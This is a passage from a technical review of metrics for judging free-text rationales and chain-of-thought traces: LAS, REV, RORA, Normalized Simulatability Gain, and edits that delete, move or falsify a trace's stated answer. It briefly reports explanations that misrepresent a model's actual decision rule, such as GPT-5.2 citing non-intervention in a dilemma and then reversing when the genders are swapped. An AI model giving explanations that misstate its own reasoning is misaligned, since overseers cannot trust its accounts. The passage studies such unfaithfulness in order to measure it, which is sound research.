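In every row, T5 did better with only the rationale than with only the question. On e-SNLI, adding the question to the rationale improved accuracy by only one point. This may be because the rationales contain complete arguments, since the e-SNLI instructions asked for self-contained ones, or because their wording gives the label away. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that explanations of the form "A is a B" tend to go with one label and "A is not a B" with another. A trained simulator can learn the label from the grammar, and a Rationale Quality of 7.77 is compatible with either possibility.

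### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) to account for leakage. Their simulator, also a T5 model, predicts the studied model's output three times for each item: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. During training, the researchers hid the input or the explanation at random so that one simulator could make all three predictions.

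The first two predictions give the item's gain. It is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference. The third prediction sets the leakage indicator, k, to 1 (leaking) if it is right and to 0 (non-leaking) if it is wrong. The score is the midpoint of the two groups' average gains:

LAS₀ = average gain over items with k = 0

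LAS₁ = average gain over items with k = 1

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose 180 of the 200 explanations in a test (90%) leak, and their average gain is 0.35. The other 20 have an average gain of −0.10, so they mislead the simulator slightly more often than they help it. The plain average is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.305, while LAS is ½ × (0.35 − 0.10) = 0.125. Hase and colleagues weighted the groups equally so that the larger one would not dominate.

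The adjustment can change which explanations look best. On common-sense questions, the simulator predicted 92.3% of answers when given explanations that one model wrote to fit an answer it had already chosen, and 90.1% when given human explanations. But the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. The best model design scored 10.3 on these questions and 6.7 on e-SNLI, where human explanations scored 4.3. Both differences from the human scores were within the margins of error.

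Hase and colleagues also tried training models to write explanations that help the simulator without revealing the answer. For one model, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 86% to 75% and raised LAS from −1.3 to 3.1, but the rise could be due to chance. Only one of the four changes in LAS from this training was statistically significant.

The researchers also judged 600 of the items themselves. Their leakage indicator correlated moderately with T5's (rank correlation 0.53), but their item-by-item gains correlated less (0.29). The explanation helped T5 on 159 items. It helped the researchers on only 50 of those and made no difference to them on 104, often because they could already predict the answer from the input. LAS measures how much an explanation helps a particular simulator, and a more knowledgeable judge may need it less.

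The choice of simulator can change the sign of the score. Human explanations on e-SNLI scored 4.3 with T5 and −1.1 with RoBERTa-Large, although the RoBERTa-Large score has a margin of error of 2.7 points. Retraining the T5 models with different random seeds gave scores of 1.7 and 5.3 for the same explanations.

### Problems with sorting explanations by leakage

A leakage indicator of this kind also flags good arguments. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) compared CoS-E with ECQA, a later collection that explains the same common-sense questions more carefully. On 120 questions, annotators found useful background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA rationales and 30% of the CoS-E ones. They judged that 83% of the ECQA rationales and 43% of the CoS-E ones leaked the answer. At least 69% of the ECQA rationales must therefore have both provided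 useful knowledge and leaked the answer.

The annotators often disagreed about whether a particular rationale leaked, but a more direct test gave similar results. People who saw a rationale and the answer options without the question picked the right answer for 78% of ECQA rationales and 43% of CoS-E ones. ECQA, the more informative collection, leaks more by either measure.

The non-leaking group has the opposite problem, because many explanations avoid leaking by containing nothing useful. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by hand:

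| CoS-E rationales | Background knowledge | No background knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 | 547 |
| Does not leak | 59 | 533 |

About 13% of the leaking rationales contained background knowledge, compared with 10% of the others, so sorting by leakage barely separated informative rationales from empty ones. One non-leaking rationale reads "This word is most relevant". Hase and colleagues used an earlier version of CoS-E that they considered better, so their non-leaking group probably had a smaller share of empty rationales.

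LAS gives the non-leaking group half the weight, however small that group is. On e-SNLI, the 3% of human explanations that don't leak therefore determine half the score. In the example with 200 explanations, one changed prediction in the non-leaking group moves LAS by 0.025, nine times as much as one in the leaking group. Hase and colleagues found that the margin of error grows when the non-leaking group is very small. In one case it was 8.6 points on a score of 2.7. If every explanation leaks, LAS is undefined because the non-leaking group is empty.

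A more basic problem is that sorting does not remove the effect of copying. LAS₁ compares a simulator that has read a leaking explanation with one that has read no explanation, so it still includes the whole benefit of being told the answer. When Jiang and colleagues calculated LAS on ECQA, human rationales scored 0.365. Vacuous rationales, which only combine the question with its answer, scored 0.425, and a sentence that only stated the answer scored 0.506.

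### Usable information and REV

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) measures how much each rationale adds to a vacuous rationale for the same answer, instead of sorting rationales into groups. This required a finer measure than right or wrong.

Information theory measures how much a text reduces uncertainty about an answer, but its standard measure assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A note with the answer to the chess question in a cipher that no one can break in practice would count as fully informative, because such a reader could decode it. V-information counts only what a chosen family of models, V, can extract. A model's penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 0 when p is 1 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The V-information in a text is how much reading it lowers the average penalty of the best model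 in the family.

REV applies this to a rationale r and a vacuous rationale b. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen and colleagues trained one model to predict the answer from b alone and another to predict it from r and b together. The score for one item is:

REV = log p(answer given r and b) − log p(answer given b)

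If the first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.8, REV is log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.47. A score near zero means the rationale adds little to the restatement, and a negative score means it lowers the probability of the right answer.

On ECQA, REV gave vacuous rationales a low score, as intended, while LAS and Rationale Quality gave them high ones. Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how much information rationales from four sources added on 230 questions. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the raters did, but the two older scores swapped the bottom two. Human rationales scored highest, at 1.39, on QuaRTz, a set of questions about how physical and other quantities relate. One question is whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and its rationale is that a denser substance weighs more for the same volume.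 Sun and colleagues note that QuaRTz rationales never reveal the correct answer, so a good measure should score them highly.

A rationale can also score low because the vacuous baseline already makes the label almost certain. If the sentence "A bishop on a light square can never get to a dark one" already leads the evaluating model to give "no" a probability of 0.98, the best possible rationale can add only 0.02. This may partly explain why human rationales scored just 0.08 on e-SNLI, where the vacuous baseline also expresses the label, for example by stating that one sentence indicates the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to rationales that follow a template such as "A implies B".

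Yes-or-no questions make the problem clear. Jiang and colleagues calculated REV on StrategyQA, a set of such questions that take several steps to answer. Human rationales scored −0.038, while the bare answer scored 0.147. A bare answer should leave the evaluating model in almost no doubt, so 0.147 is probably close to the highest possible score, and there was little room for real reasons to raise the score.

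The evaluating models also receive only the vacuous sentence and the rationale, not the original question, so a rationale that repeats the question gives them new information. In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a rationale that only restated the question scored 0.436, higher than any rationale in their main comparisons.

Even when REV works as intended, it measures how much a rationale supports an answer, whether or not the answer is right. Chen and colleagues applied it to chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly, with an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly, with an average of 0.99. Chains of thought that led to wrong answers scored about as high as those that led to right ones.

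### RORA, which trains the judge to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA, a three-step method for measuring what a rationale contributes apart from the parts that leak the answer. Unlike REV, it uses the question alone as its baseline.

In the first step, a very small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale without the question. The researchers calculate how much each word contributes to the model's predictions and average this over the whole dataset. Words whose average is above a threshold count as leaking. The model is deliberately too small to follow an argument, so it has to rely on shortcuts such as the word "True" in "The answer is True."

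The second step rewrites the flagged words once for each possible answer. A model sees the question, the rest of the rationale and the answer assigned to that version, then fills in the flagged words. For example, if the chess note is "Diagonal moves keep the colour. The answer is no," one version keeps "The answer is no" and the other says "The answer is yes." Words that depend on the assigned answer change with it, while most other flagged words stay the same, so the researchers can flag words liberally without destroying the argument.

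In the third step, a larger model, the evaluator, learns to answer the question from all the versions. The correct answer stays the same in each, so the evaluator has to answer "no" even when the note ends with "The answer is yes." An additional penalty discourages it from relying on anything that works in one version but not in the others. The last sentence of the note is now useless to it, but the sentence about diagonal moves still helps. The final score uses the original, unedited rationales:

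RORA = average of [log p(answer given question and rationale) − log p(answer given question)]

The first probability comes from the trained evaluator, and the second from a model of the same kind that sees no rationales. On StrategyQA, Jiang and colleagues compared four kinds of text:

| Score on StrategyQA | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
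| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Rationale Quality | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only the full version of RORA ranks both kinds of human rationale above the vacuous rationale and the bare answer. Adding the answer to a human rationale barely changes its RORA score but nearly triples its Rationale Quality. Without the three steps, the same formula gives the bare answer a score of 0.673, when the full uncertainty of a two-option question is only 0.693. The scales differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

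RORA did not remove all of the leakage here, since the bare answer still scored a third as high as the human rationale. It removed more with a stronger evaluator, DeBERTa, which gave the bare answer 0.024 and the human rationale 0.381. On ECQA, human rationales scored 1.30 and the bare answer 0.025. Human rationales from CoS-E scored 0.398, not far above the 0.325 for vacuous ones, which fits the large share of empty rationales that Sun and colleagues found by hand.

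Human ratings offer weaker support for RORA. People rated how much new information four models' rationales gave on 229 StrategyQA questions. RORA ranked the models in the same order as the raters, but so did Rationale Quality, which has no protection against leakage. For individual rationales, the correlation with human ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA's correlation accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so it is better suited to comparing collections of rationales than to judging a single one.

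Blanking out the flagged words would be simpler, but Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models can use the gaps to infer the answer. For example, the grammar of "A bishop does ___ reach a dark square" still reveals the answer. The gap almost certainly hides "not", because an affirmative sentence would normally have "reaches".

Training the evaluator on both the original and the blanked text does not solve this either, because the evaluator can learn to copy the answer where it is visible and use the argument where it is not. In a small mathematical example constructed to test this, that strategy is the best one for both kinds of text, so the penalty for relying on differences between versions never applies and leaking rationales would still get higher scores. Versions with a *wrong* answer avoid this problem because copying that answer gives the wrong result.

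RORA relies on the small model to detect words that leak the answer. Sun and colleagues noticed that every ECQA rationale explains the correct option before the others, so a trained evaluator could choose whichever option comes first. Because this cue lies in the order of the sentences, it may survive RORA's rewriting and contribute to the high score of ECQA rationales. The result also depends on the threshold for flagging words and the strength of the penalty, and a penalty that is too strong pushes all scores towards zero. RORA does not check whether a rationale is true, and the human raters were also told to ignore this.

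### Testing an explanation on a different question

Another way to handle leakage is to test the explanation on a question whose answer it doesn't state. Sia and colleagues did this for e-SNLI and a related dataset with images. Suppose a model accepts that a picture shows a dog barking at a girl, and the explanation is "The dog is an animal." Their method rewrites the claim as "The animal is barking at the girl" and checks whether the model accepts that too. If not, the explanation is inconsistent with the model's behaviour. No separate judge reads the explanation, so none can copy the answer from it. The method requires explanations that state a simple relation between two things, and Jiang and colleagues argue that free-text rationales are usually too complex for it.

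More recent work gives the explanation to a language model and asks it to predict another model's behaviour on a related input. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For example, a model decides whether a described patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other models, the predictors, then predict its decision about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. Each predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The predictors see the first decision both times, so an explanation can't improve their predictions by restating it.

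The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, NSG is 9/30, or 0.3. Across 7,000 pairs of inputs, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points depending on the model, an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from a different model that had made the same decision. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain something specific to that model, beyond a plausible argument for the decision.

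Some explanations misled all five predictors, at rates ranging from about 6% to 15% depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This design removes restatement of the original answer but may leave some signalling. An explanation that describes the decision as close could help a predictor guess that a small change would reverse it, without giving any reason for the decision. NSG also measures something different from REV or RORA. A model that consistently follows a bad rule and describes it accurately would score well, so a high NSG does not mean that the explanation helps a judge tell whether the answer is right.

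*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a similar comparison to train models. One simulator sees the original question, the model's chain of thought and its answer, while another sees only the question and answer. Both predict the model's answer to a changed question. The chain of thought counts as actively helpful if only the first simulator is right and actively harmful if only the second is right. Training on this signal raised a combined measure of hits and false alarms by 35 points when the changed question left out a hint, such as a professor's opinion. On more general variations of a question, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

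The difference probably comes from what each task requires. To produce training examples for the hints, Hase and Potts had the model rewrite its chain of thought to state outright that the hint had influenced it. An honest admission like this is useful, but it also gives the answer to a simulator that has to decide whether the hint mattered, so the simulator does not have to check any reasoning.

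Current language models can often do the task themselves, which also makes them difficult to use as simulators. Poché and colleagues selected items so that the classifier under study was right on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct class would score 50%. With only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have given the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For the class "dentist", one method's explanation listed terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another's listed "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both methods had the same average score, 71.2%, on the group of classes that included dentists.

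Hase and Potts reduced this problem by keeping only the general variations on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. The simulator's own answer then leads to the wrong prediction, so it has to rely on the chain of thought. Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the model's errors in the test and scoring a label-leaking dummy, like the one described earlier, alongside the real explanations.

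How often a simulator guesses can also distort the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) let the simulator decline to guess. On one set of questions, reading chains of thought raised the share that GPT-3.5 predicted correctly from 47.9% to 71.2%. It also guessed on more of the questions, 94.0% compared with 62.3%, while its accuracy when it guessed stayed at about 76%. The chains of thought may have helped it with questions it could not predict without them, or they may have made it guess more often on questions it could have predicted anyway. Requiring a guess both with and without the chains of thought would distinguish the two.

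The style of the explanation seems to matter less. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the simulator and found that explanations rewritten as fluent prose produced only very small gains.

### What the scores can do for long reasoning traces

The older scores suit explanations of a sentence or two. A long reasoning trace usually ends with its answer, so the LAS indicator would mark almost every trace as leaking. The score would then be unstable or undefined. REV relies on evaluator models trained with good human rationales, which rarely exist for long traces.

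RORA needs a rewritten version of each rationale for every possible answer, which means two versions for StrategyQA, five for ECQA and a thousand for AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its word-flagging step would also work poorly there, because a number that is the answer to one problem may be an ordinary intermediate result in another. Mayne and colleagues' method is easier to extend, and their conclusions held when they replaced explanations with chains of thought.

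Cutting the trace short to see when it becomes useful is more practical. *Reasoning that Travels* splits each of a stronger model's traces into ten parts and gives a weaker model the first part, then the first two, and so on. Depending on the mode, the weaker model either must answer immediately or can continue the reasoning first. With complete traces, the weaker models came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on AIME, 0.5 on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, but the reasons for their success differed greatly.

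When the weaker models had to answer AIME problems immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace, so most of the trace's benefit looks like copying. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that point, largely because the weaker models could already answer some of the questions. When the models could continue reasoning on AIME, 88.1% of first correct answers came before the answer appeared in the trace. The weaker models solved between 16% and 46% of the problems unaided, so some of these successes would have happened without the trace. The rest suggest that a partial argument can help a judge who has time to build on it.

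ZebraLogic shows that a single leakage point is too crude a measure when an answer has many parts. When the weaker models had to answer immediately, 40.1% of their first correct solutions came before the trace had stated the complete answer, but by then the trace had already stated 82.8% of the answer's components on average across all first correct solutions. When the models could continue reasoning, that average was only 37.7%. All these percentages come from problems that the stronger model solved correctly, so they do not show how often the weaker models would have copied a wrong answer.

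## Removing, moving or falsifying the stated answer

Cutting a trace short is one of several edits that can stop a judge from copying the conclusion. An experimenter can also delete or move the line that states the answer, replace the answer with a wrong one, or rewrite all the text that depends on the answer. These edits test different things, and most leave the answer somewhere in the text.

### Five edits to one short chain

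Suppose a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 47 rolls. A model has to work out how many are left, and its chain of thought is "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 47 = 25. The answer is 25."

| Edit | Edited chain | What a judge can still copy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the answer line | 6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 47 = 25. | 25, from the last equation |
| Cut before the answer first appears | 6 × 12 = 72. | Nothing, but the subtraction is missing too |
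| Move the answer | The answer is 25. 6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 47 = 25. | 25, from the first line or the last |
| Replace the answer | 6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 47 = 25. The answer is 35. | 35 from the last line, or 25 from the equation |
| Rewrite everything that depends on it | 6 × 12 = 82. 82 − 47 = 35. The answer is 35. | Only 35 |

Deleting the answer line still leaves the result in the last equation, so a judge can answer correctly by copying the last number, without doing any arithmetic. Ending the chain at "72 − 47 =" would leave the judge to do the subtraction, so the chain would still entail the answer but no longer state it.

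Truncating the text just before the answer first appears also removes later repetitions of the answer, such as a check that 25 + 47 = 72. Hints and partial answers before that point remain, and any reasoning after it is lost.

Moving the answer doesn't prevent copying, but it shows whether the judge gives extra weight to whatever comes last.

Replacing the stated answer makes it contradict the working, so a judge who copies the last line says 35 and one who follows the working says 25. Experimenters can falsify a reference answer for the same purpose. However, the contradiction is itself a clue, because a judge may notice that the last line doesn't match the equation before it and become suspicious without checking either.

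Rewriting every dependent span removes that clue. The only mistake in the rewritten chain is in the multiplication, so the judge has to check 6 × 12 to find it. But this edit replaces the original argument with a false one, so it can't show how much the original argument helped. RORA's counterfactual rewriting changes only the words that leak and tries to keep the argument.

### Asking a fresh reader to guess

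An experimenter can check an edit by showing the edited text to a reader who has not seen the question and asking what the text concludes. Sullivan and Koller (2026) used this design in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* to measure how readable models' reasoning stays after reinforcement learning. Three small language models read between 0% and 90% of a model's reasoning about a school arithmetic problem and guessed the answer that model had submitted. The researchers withheld the problem so that the readers couldn't solve it themselves, and counted a guess as correct if it matched the submitted answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the paper's example, which adds up two purchases, readers can guess the total before the text states it.

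A reader may guess the conclusion from the edited text by following a good argument, not just by finding a leftover statement of it, so it helps to use two readers. One should be a reader that can't follow the argument, such as a rule that copies the last number in the text, and the other should be a capable reader. If the rule finds the conclusion, the edit has left a statement of it behind. If only the capable reader finds it, either the argument or a subtler signal revealed it. Both readers should also guess without the text, to measure how often they are right by luck.

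The answer may still be in the text even if a reader fails to guess it. Sullivan and Koller found that outside readers recovered fewer answers from Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning than from the same models trained on written solutions. They interpret this as a sign that reinforcement learning had made the reasoning harder to follow. The reader should therefore be at least as capable as the judge and familiar with the kind of text being tested.

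### Deleting the answer line

Researchers often test which steps of a chain matter by corrupting some of them and measuring how much accuracy falls. Garcia tested whether this method identifies the important reasoning or just the place where the answer is written. Garcia took worked GSM8K solutions that end with "The answer is" and a number, divided each into thirds, and put errors into one third at a time, for example by changing a plus to a minus or adding one to a number. A model then read the problem with the chain and gave its answer.

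| Accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact chain | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third corrupted | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third corrupted | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points with the answer line in place, but by only 4 points without it. The corruption had mainly destroyed the stated answer, but someone who ran only the usual test would have concluded that the last steps contain the crucial reasoning.

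The figure of 19 is imprecise because it divides by a small number, the 4-point loss, whose margin of error runs from 0.8 to 7.2 points. That range would put the ratio anywhere from about 11 to 95. The paper also gives the sample size behind the 76-point loss as 100 problems in some places and 300 in another. The main finding doesn't depend on the exact ratio, and other models showed the same pattern. For Qwen 2.5-14B, the loss fell from 17 points to 2. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, it fell from 63 points to 3.

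The pattern reversed when the chains had no answer line. Garcia built 60 chains that set up the key quantities early and never restated the answer. Corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it only to 70%.

Qwen 2.5-3B got 6% of problems right from the question alone, 97% with the full chain and 96% with the answer line removed. The model therefore seems to have needed the answer line for very little of the gain. This doesn't establish that it followed the working, because school arithmetic solutions normally end, like the baker's, with the equation that produces the answer.

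A second experiment varied the working and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition:

| Accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct working | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted working | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the quality of the working. Changing the answer line from wrong to right raised accuracy by 60 points when the working was correct and by 93 when it was corrupted. Correcting the working added 38 points when the answer line was wrong, but only 5 when it was right, because there was little left to gain. A study that tested only correct answer lines would therefore have missed most of the working's effect. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

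The sentence that replaces the answer line can also affect the score. Garcia first used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With that ending, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the right number in 94 of 100 cases. With "The calculation above gives the result.", accuracy was higher but still only 27%, compared with 61% with the original answer line. In another test on 500 problems, three neutral sentences gave accuracies of 61%, 70% and 75%. An experimenter who tries only one replacement can therefore mistake the effect of its wording for the effect of removing the answer.

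### Putting a wrong answer after correct working

The most direct test of copying keeps the working correct and replaces only the stated answer with a wrong one. The last column of the table gives the share of all problems on which the model repeated the wrong answer.

| Model | Question only, right | Right answer line, right | Wrong answer line, right | Followed the wrong line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
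| Qwen 2.5-3B | 6% | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 5% | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.5% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0% | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 30% | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The smaller models could use the working when no answer was stated. With the answer line removed, Qwen 2.5-7B gave the right number 99% of the time if minus signs are ignored, so the problem was not an inability to follow the arithmetic.

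The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on how the test was worded and scored. It comes from a version with a more emphatic wrong ending, and the scoring ignored stray minus signs. Counting only exact matches lowers it to 30%, although the model still never gave the right answer. With the simpler ending, the model followed the wrong ending 59% of the time and was right 41%.

The first four models in the table were given the emphatic ending and the last two the simpler one, so the table exaggerates the effect of size. With the simpler ending throughout, the rate of following the wrong line in the Qwen 2.5 family fell from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The 32B model resisted the wrong line even on problems it couldn't answer immediately from the question, following it on one of 70.

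Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own reasoning chains, kept the 147 that reached the right answer, and added a final line with a wrong answer to each. The model followed that line 69% of the time, about as often as it did with chains it hadn't written.

Position made a large difference. When the wrong answer appeared in a heading before the problem, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time and got 94% of problems right. When the final sentence contained no answer, the planted wrong answer appeared in none of 100 cases, so the effect also depends on what the last line says.

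Moving an answer can also disrupt the text. In another experiment, Garcia put the answer at the beginning, middle or end of the chain itself. With the right answer at the beginning, accuracy was only 15%, compared with 94% when it came at the end. Models rarely followed a wrong answer at the beginning (5%), but given the low accuracy with the right answer there, this doesn't show that they were sceptical. Anyone who moves a wrong answer should therefore move the right one in the same way and check that the judge can still do the task.

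### Garcia's protocol and its scope

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that corrupts parts of a chain:

1. Compare accuracy with the chain and with the question alone. If the chain doesn't significantly improve accuracy, the model may be ignoring it, and damage to the chain reveals little.
2. Record where the chains state their answer. A fixed position, such as the last line, is a possible confound.
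3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the chains end with an answer line, the study should also repeat the whole test without that line. If the most sensitive position then shifts, the first result reflected where the answer was, not where the reasoning happened. One of Garcia's own results failed the question-only requirement. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 18% of the 60 specially built problems with the chain and 8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, so the paper treats the model's pattern on those chains as descriptive only.

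Garcia limits the main claims to chains with an explicit answer line and to open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Garcia tested no larger or closed frontier models, and only one kind of corruption, which keeps the sentences grammatical but makes the arithmetic or logic wrong.

The results also concern how a model reads a finished chain, not how it writes one. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own chain and asked for an answer, the model was right 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the complete chain, so the answer emerged as the model wrote. It is unclear why the same model then gives so much weight to a stated answer. It may treat final statements as authoritative, complete a familiar format, or favour recent text. Instruction tuning is probably not the main cause, because Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong stated answer 90% of the time without it and 59% with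 it.

### Carrying a wrong answer through the text

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used the strongest edit, in which the reasoning supports the wrong answer. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to put one plausible error into a correct trace and carry it through to the conclusion. In their example, two oranges at $3 each come to $5 on a shopping bill, so the total is $13 instead of $14.

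Each edited trace had to stay within 15% of the original's length, avoid giveaway words such as "error" or "incorrect", and give a wrong final answer. The length limit was hard to meet for some subjects. About 97% of edited traces for LSAT logic questions met it, compared with 68% for competition mathematics and 55% for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

These checks can't ensure that planted errors resemble natural ones. Roytburg and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini judge whether traces were correct. On the LSAT questions, its balanced accuracy was 65% with planted errors and 83% with errors that the reasoning models had made themselves. On mathematics, it did better with planted errors, scoring 87% compared with 79%. The planted and natural sets contained different problems, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a judge's score on planted errors doesn't reliably predict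 its score on natural ones.

### Finding where the answer first appears

Cutting a text before it reveals the answer requires finding where it first does so. For AIME problems, *Reasoning that Travels* divides each trace into ten parts and counts the answer as revealed at the first part that contains the correct number standing alone. This rule can place the reveal too early if the same number appears as an intermediate result. In the immediate-answer test, 94.5% of first correct answers came at or after that point, a figure that may therefore be slightly too high.

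Exact matching doesn't work for multiple-choice questions or logic grids, because a trace can state those answers in many ways. For these, the researchers gave a DeepSeek model the correct answer and the ten parts of the trace, and asked it to find the first part that stated the complete answer. If a statement ran across two parts, the later one counted. The model's labels matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked.

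A logic grid puzzle might ask who lives in each house and which phone each person owns. These facts appear in a trace one at a time, so the DeepSeek model also recorded when each one first appeared. It counted a fact only if the house, the attribute and the value appeared together, and ignored anything a reader would have to infer.

Roytburg and colleagues used pattern matching for mathematics to find phrases such as "the answer is" followed by the correct result. For the other subjects, a Gemma model judged whether each sentence committed to an option. These detectors were less reliable. The mathematics detector missed about a quarter of the stated answers that humans had labeled, so some text it passed as answer-free still contained the answer.

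Their results show that a fixed cut is unsafe and that the cut has to come at a different place in each text. In traces where the detectors found an answer, the median first appearance was 87% to 89% of the way through, depending on the subject. Removing the last tenth of each of these traces would therefore leave the answer in more than half of them. In 10% to 16% of traces, the answer appeared before the halfway point.

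These detectors all need to know the answer in advance. When it is unknown, agreement between several models reading the trace can help detect it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, four weaker models answered AIME problems from increasingly long portions of a trace. When all four first agreed, the correct answer had already appeared in the trace in 67% of cases. When they agreed on the same answer at two successive lengths, it had already appeared in 92%.

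### What weaker models do with a truncated trace

*Reasoning that Travels* examines how a partial trace helps a weaker model solve AIME problems it had failed without any of the trace. In 494 cases, the model succeeded when it could continue the reasoning from a partial trace in which the answer had not yet appeared. In 235 of these, the partial trace mainly set up an approach, such as working out which positions in a game are losing ones. In 234, it contained concrete intermediate results, and the remaining 25 were mixed or unclear.

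A DeepSeek model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with it in 42 of the 50 cases they checked. Copying a stated answer can't explain these successes, but luck may explain some of them, because a weaker model tried each problem with several lengths of trace and the researchers counted the first success.

Roytburg and colleagues used truncated traces to compare 12 reasoning models. They cut correct traces after every three sentences and had Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B continue from each cut. A reasoning model's score was the weaker models' average accuracy over the full length of its traces. They then recalculated the score using only the portions in which their detector had found no answer.

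Kimi-K2-Thinking's mathematics score fell from 0.60 to 0.43, moving it from first place to sixth, and on GPQA it fell from second to ninth. OpenReasoning-32B's mathematics score hardly changed, from 0.577 to 0.580. The rankings before and after were similar for mathematics and the LSAT (correlations of 0.87 and 0.92) but less so for GPQA (0.61). Early answers therefore explained much of Kimi-K2-Thinking's lead, but not the general differences between models.

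The corrected scores also have a weakness, because traces that state their answer early contribute less to the average. This probably explains why QwQ-32B's mathematics score rose from 0.53 to 0.55 when the portions containing the answer were removed. Comparing scores on the same problems and the same cuts would avoid this.

The researchers also tried traces that ended in a wrong answer. The models that wrote the traces ranked similarly on right and wrong ones, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81. This suggests that the best traces weren't simply the easiest to copy from, because the models that wrote them would then have misled readers the most when they were wrong. The weaker models still did an average of 33 points worse with wrong traces, though the problems that produced those traces were probably harder as well.

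### Where to cut, and what the cut removes

The main objection to cutting is that it removes reasoning along with the answer. The guess "25" may appear early in a trace, and the derivation and checks that follow may make up most of the text. Cutting before the guess would discard nearly the whole argument, and the judge's lower score would make the argument look less useful than it was.

In one of Garcia's tests, a model read correct arithmetic chains one step at a time. Its accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 27% after two, 53% after three and 77% after four, and reached 99% with the complete chain. The final 22-point gain came from adding the remaining steps and the answer line together, so we can't tell from truncation alone how much each contributed.

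Adding the bare conclusion back to the cut text can help show how much of the judge's drop in accuracy comes from losing the answer and how much from losing reasoning. In the earlier example with 100 questions, the judge got 82 right with full rationales. Suppose it gets 63 right when the rationales are cut off before the answer, and 80 when the conclusion is added back. Restoring the conclusion recovers 17 of the 19 lost points, so the missing reasoning accounts for only 2. If the score had risen only to 67, most of the loss would have come from the missing reasoning.

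A cut is also less severe if the judge is allowed to continue the reasoning, because the judge can supply a missing step itself. The question-only condition must then let the judge reason too, or the experiment will attribute to the text reasoning that the judge did alone.

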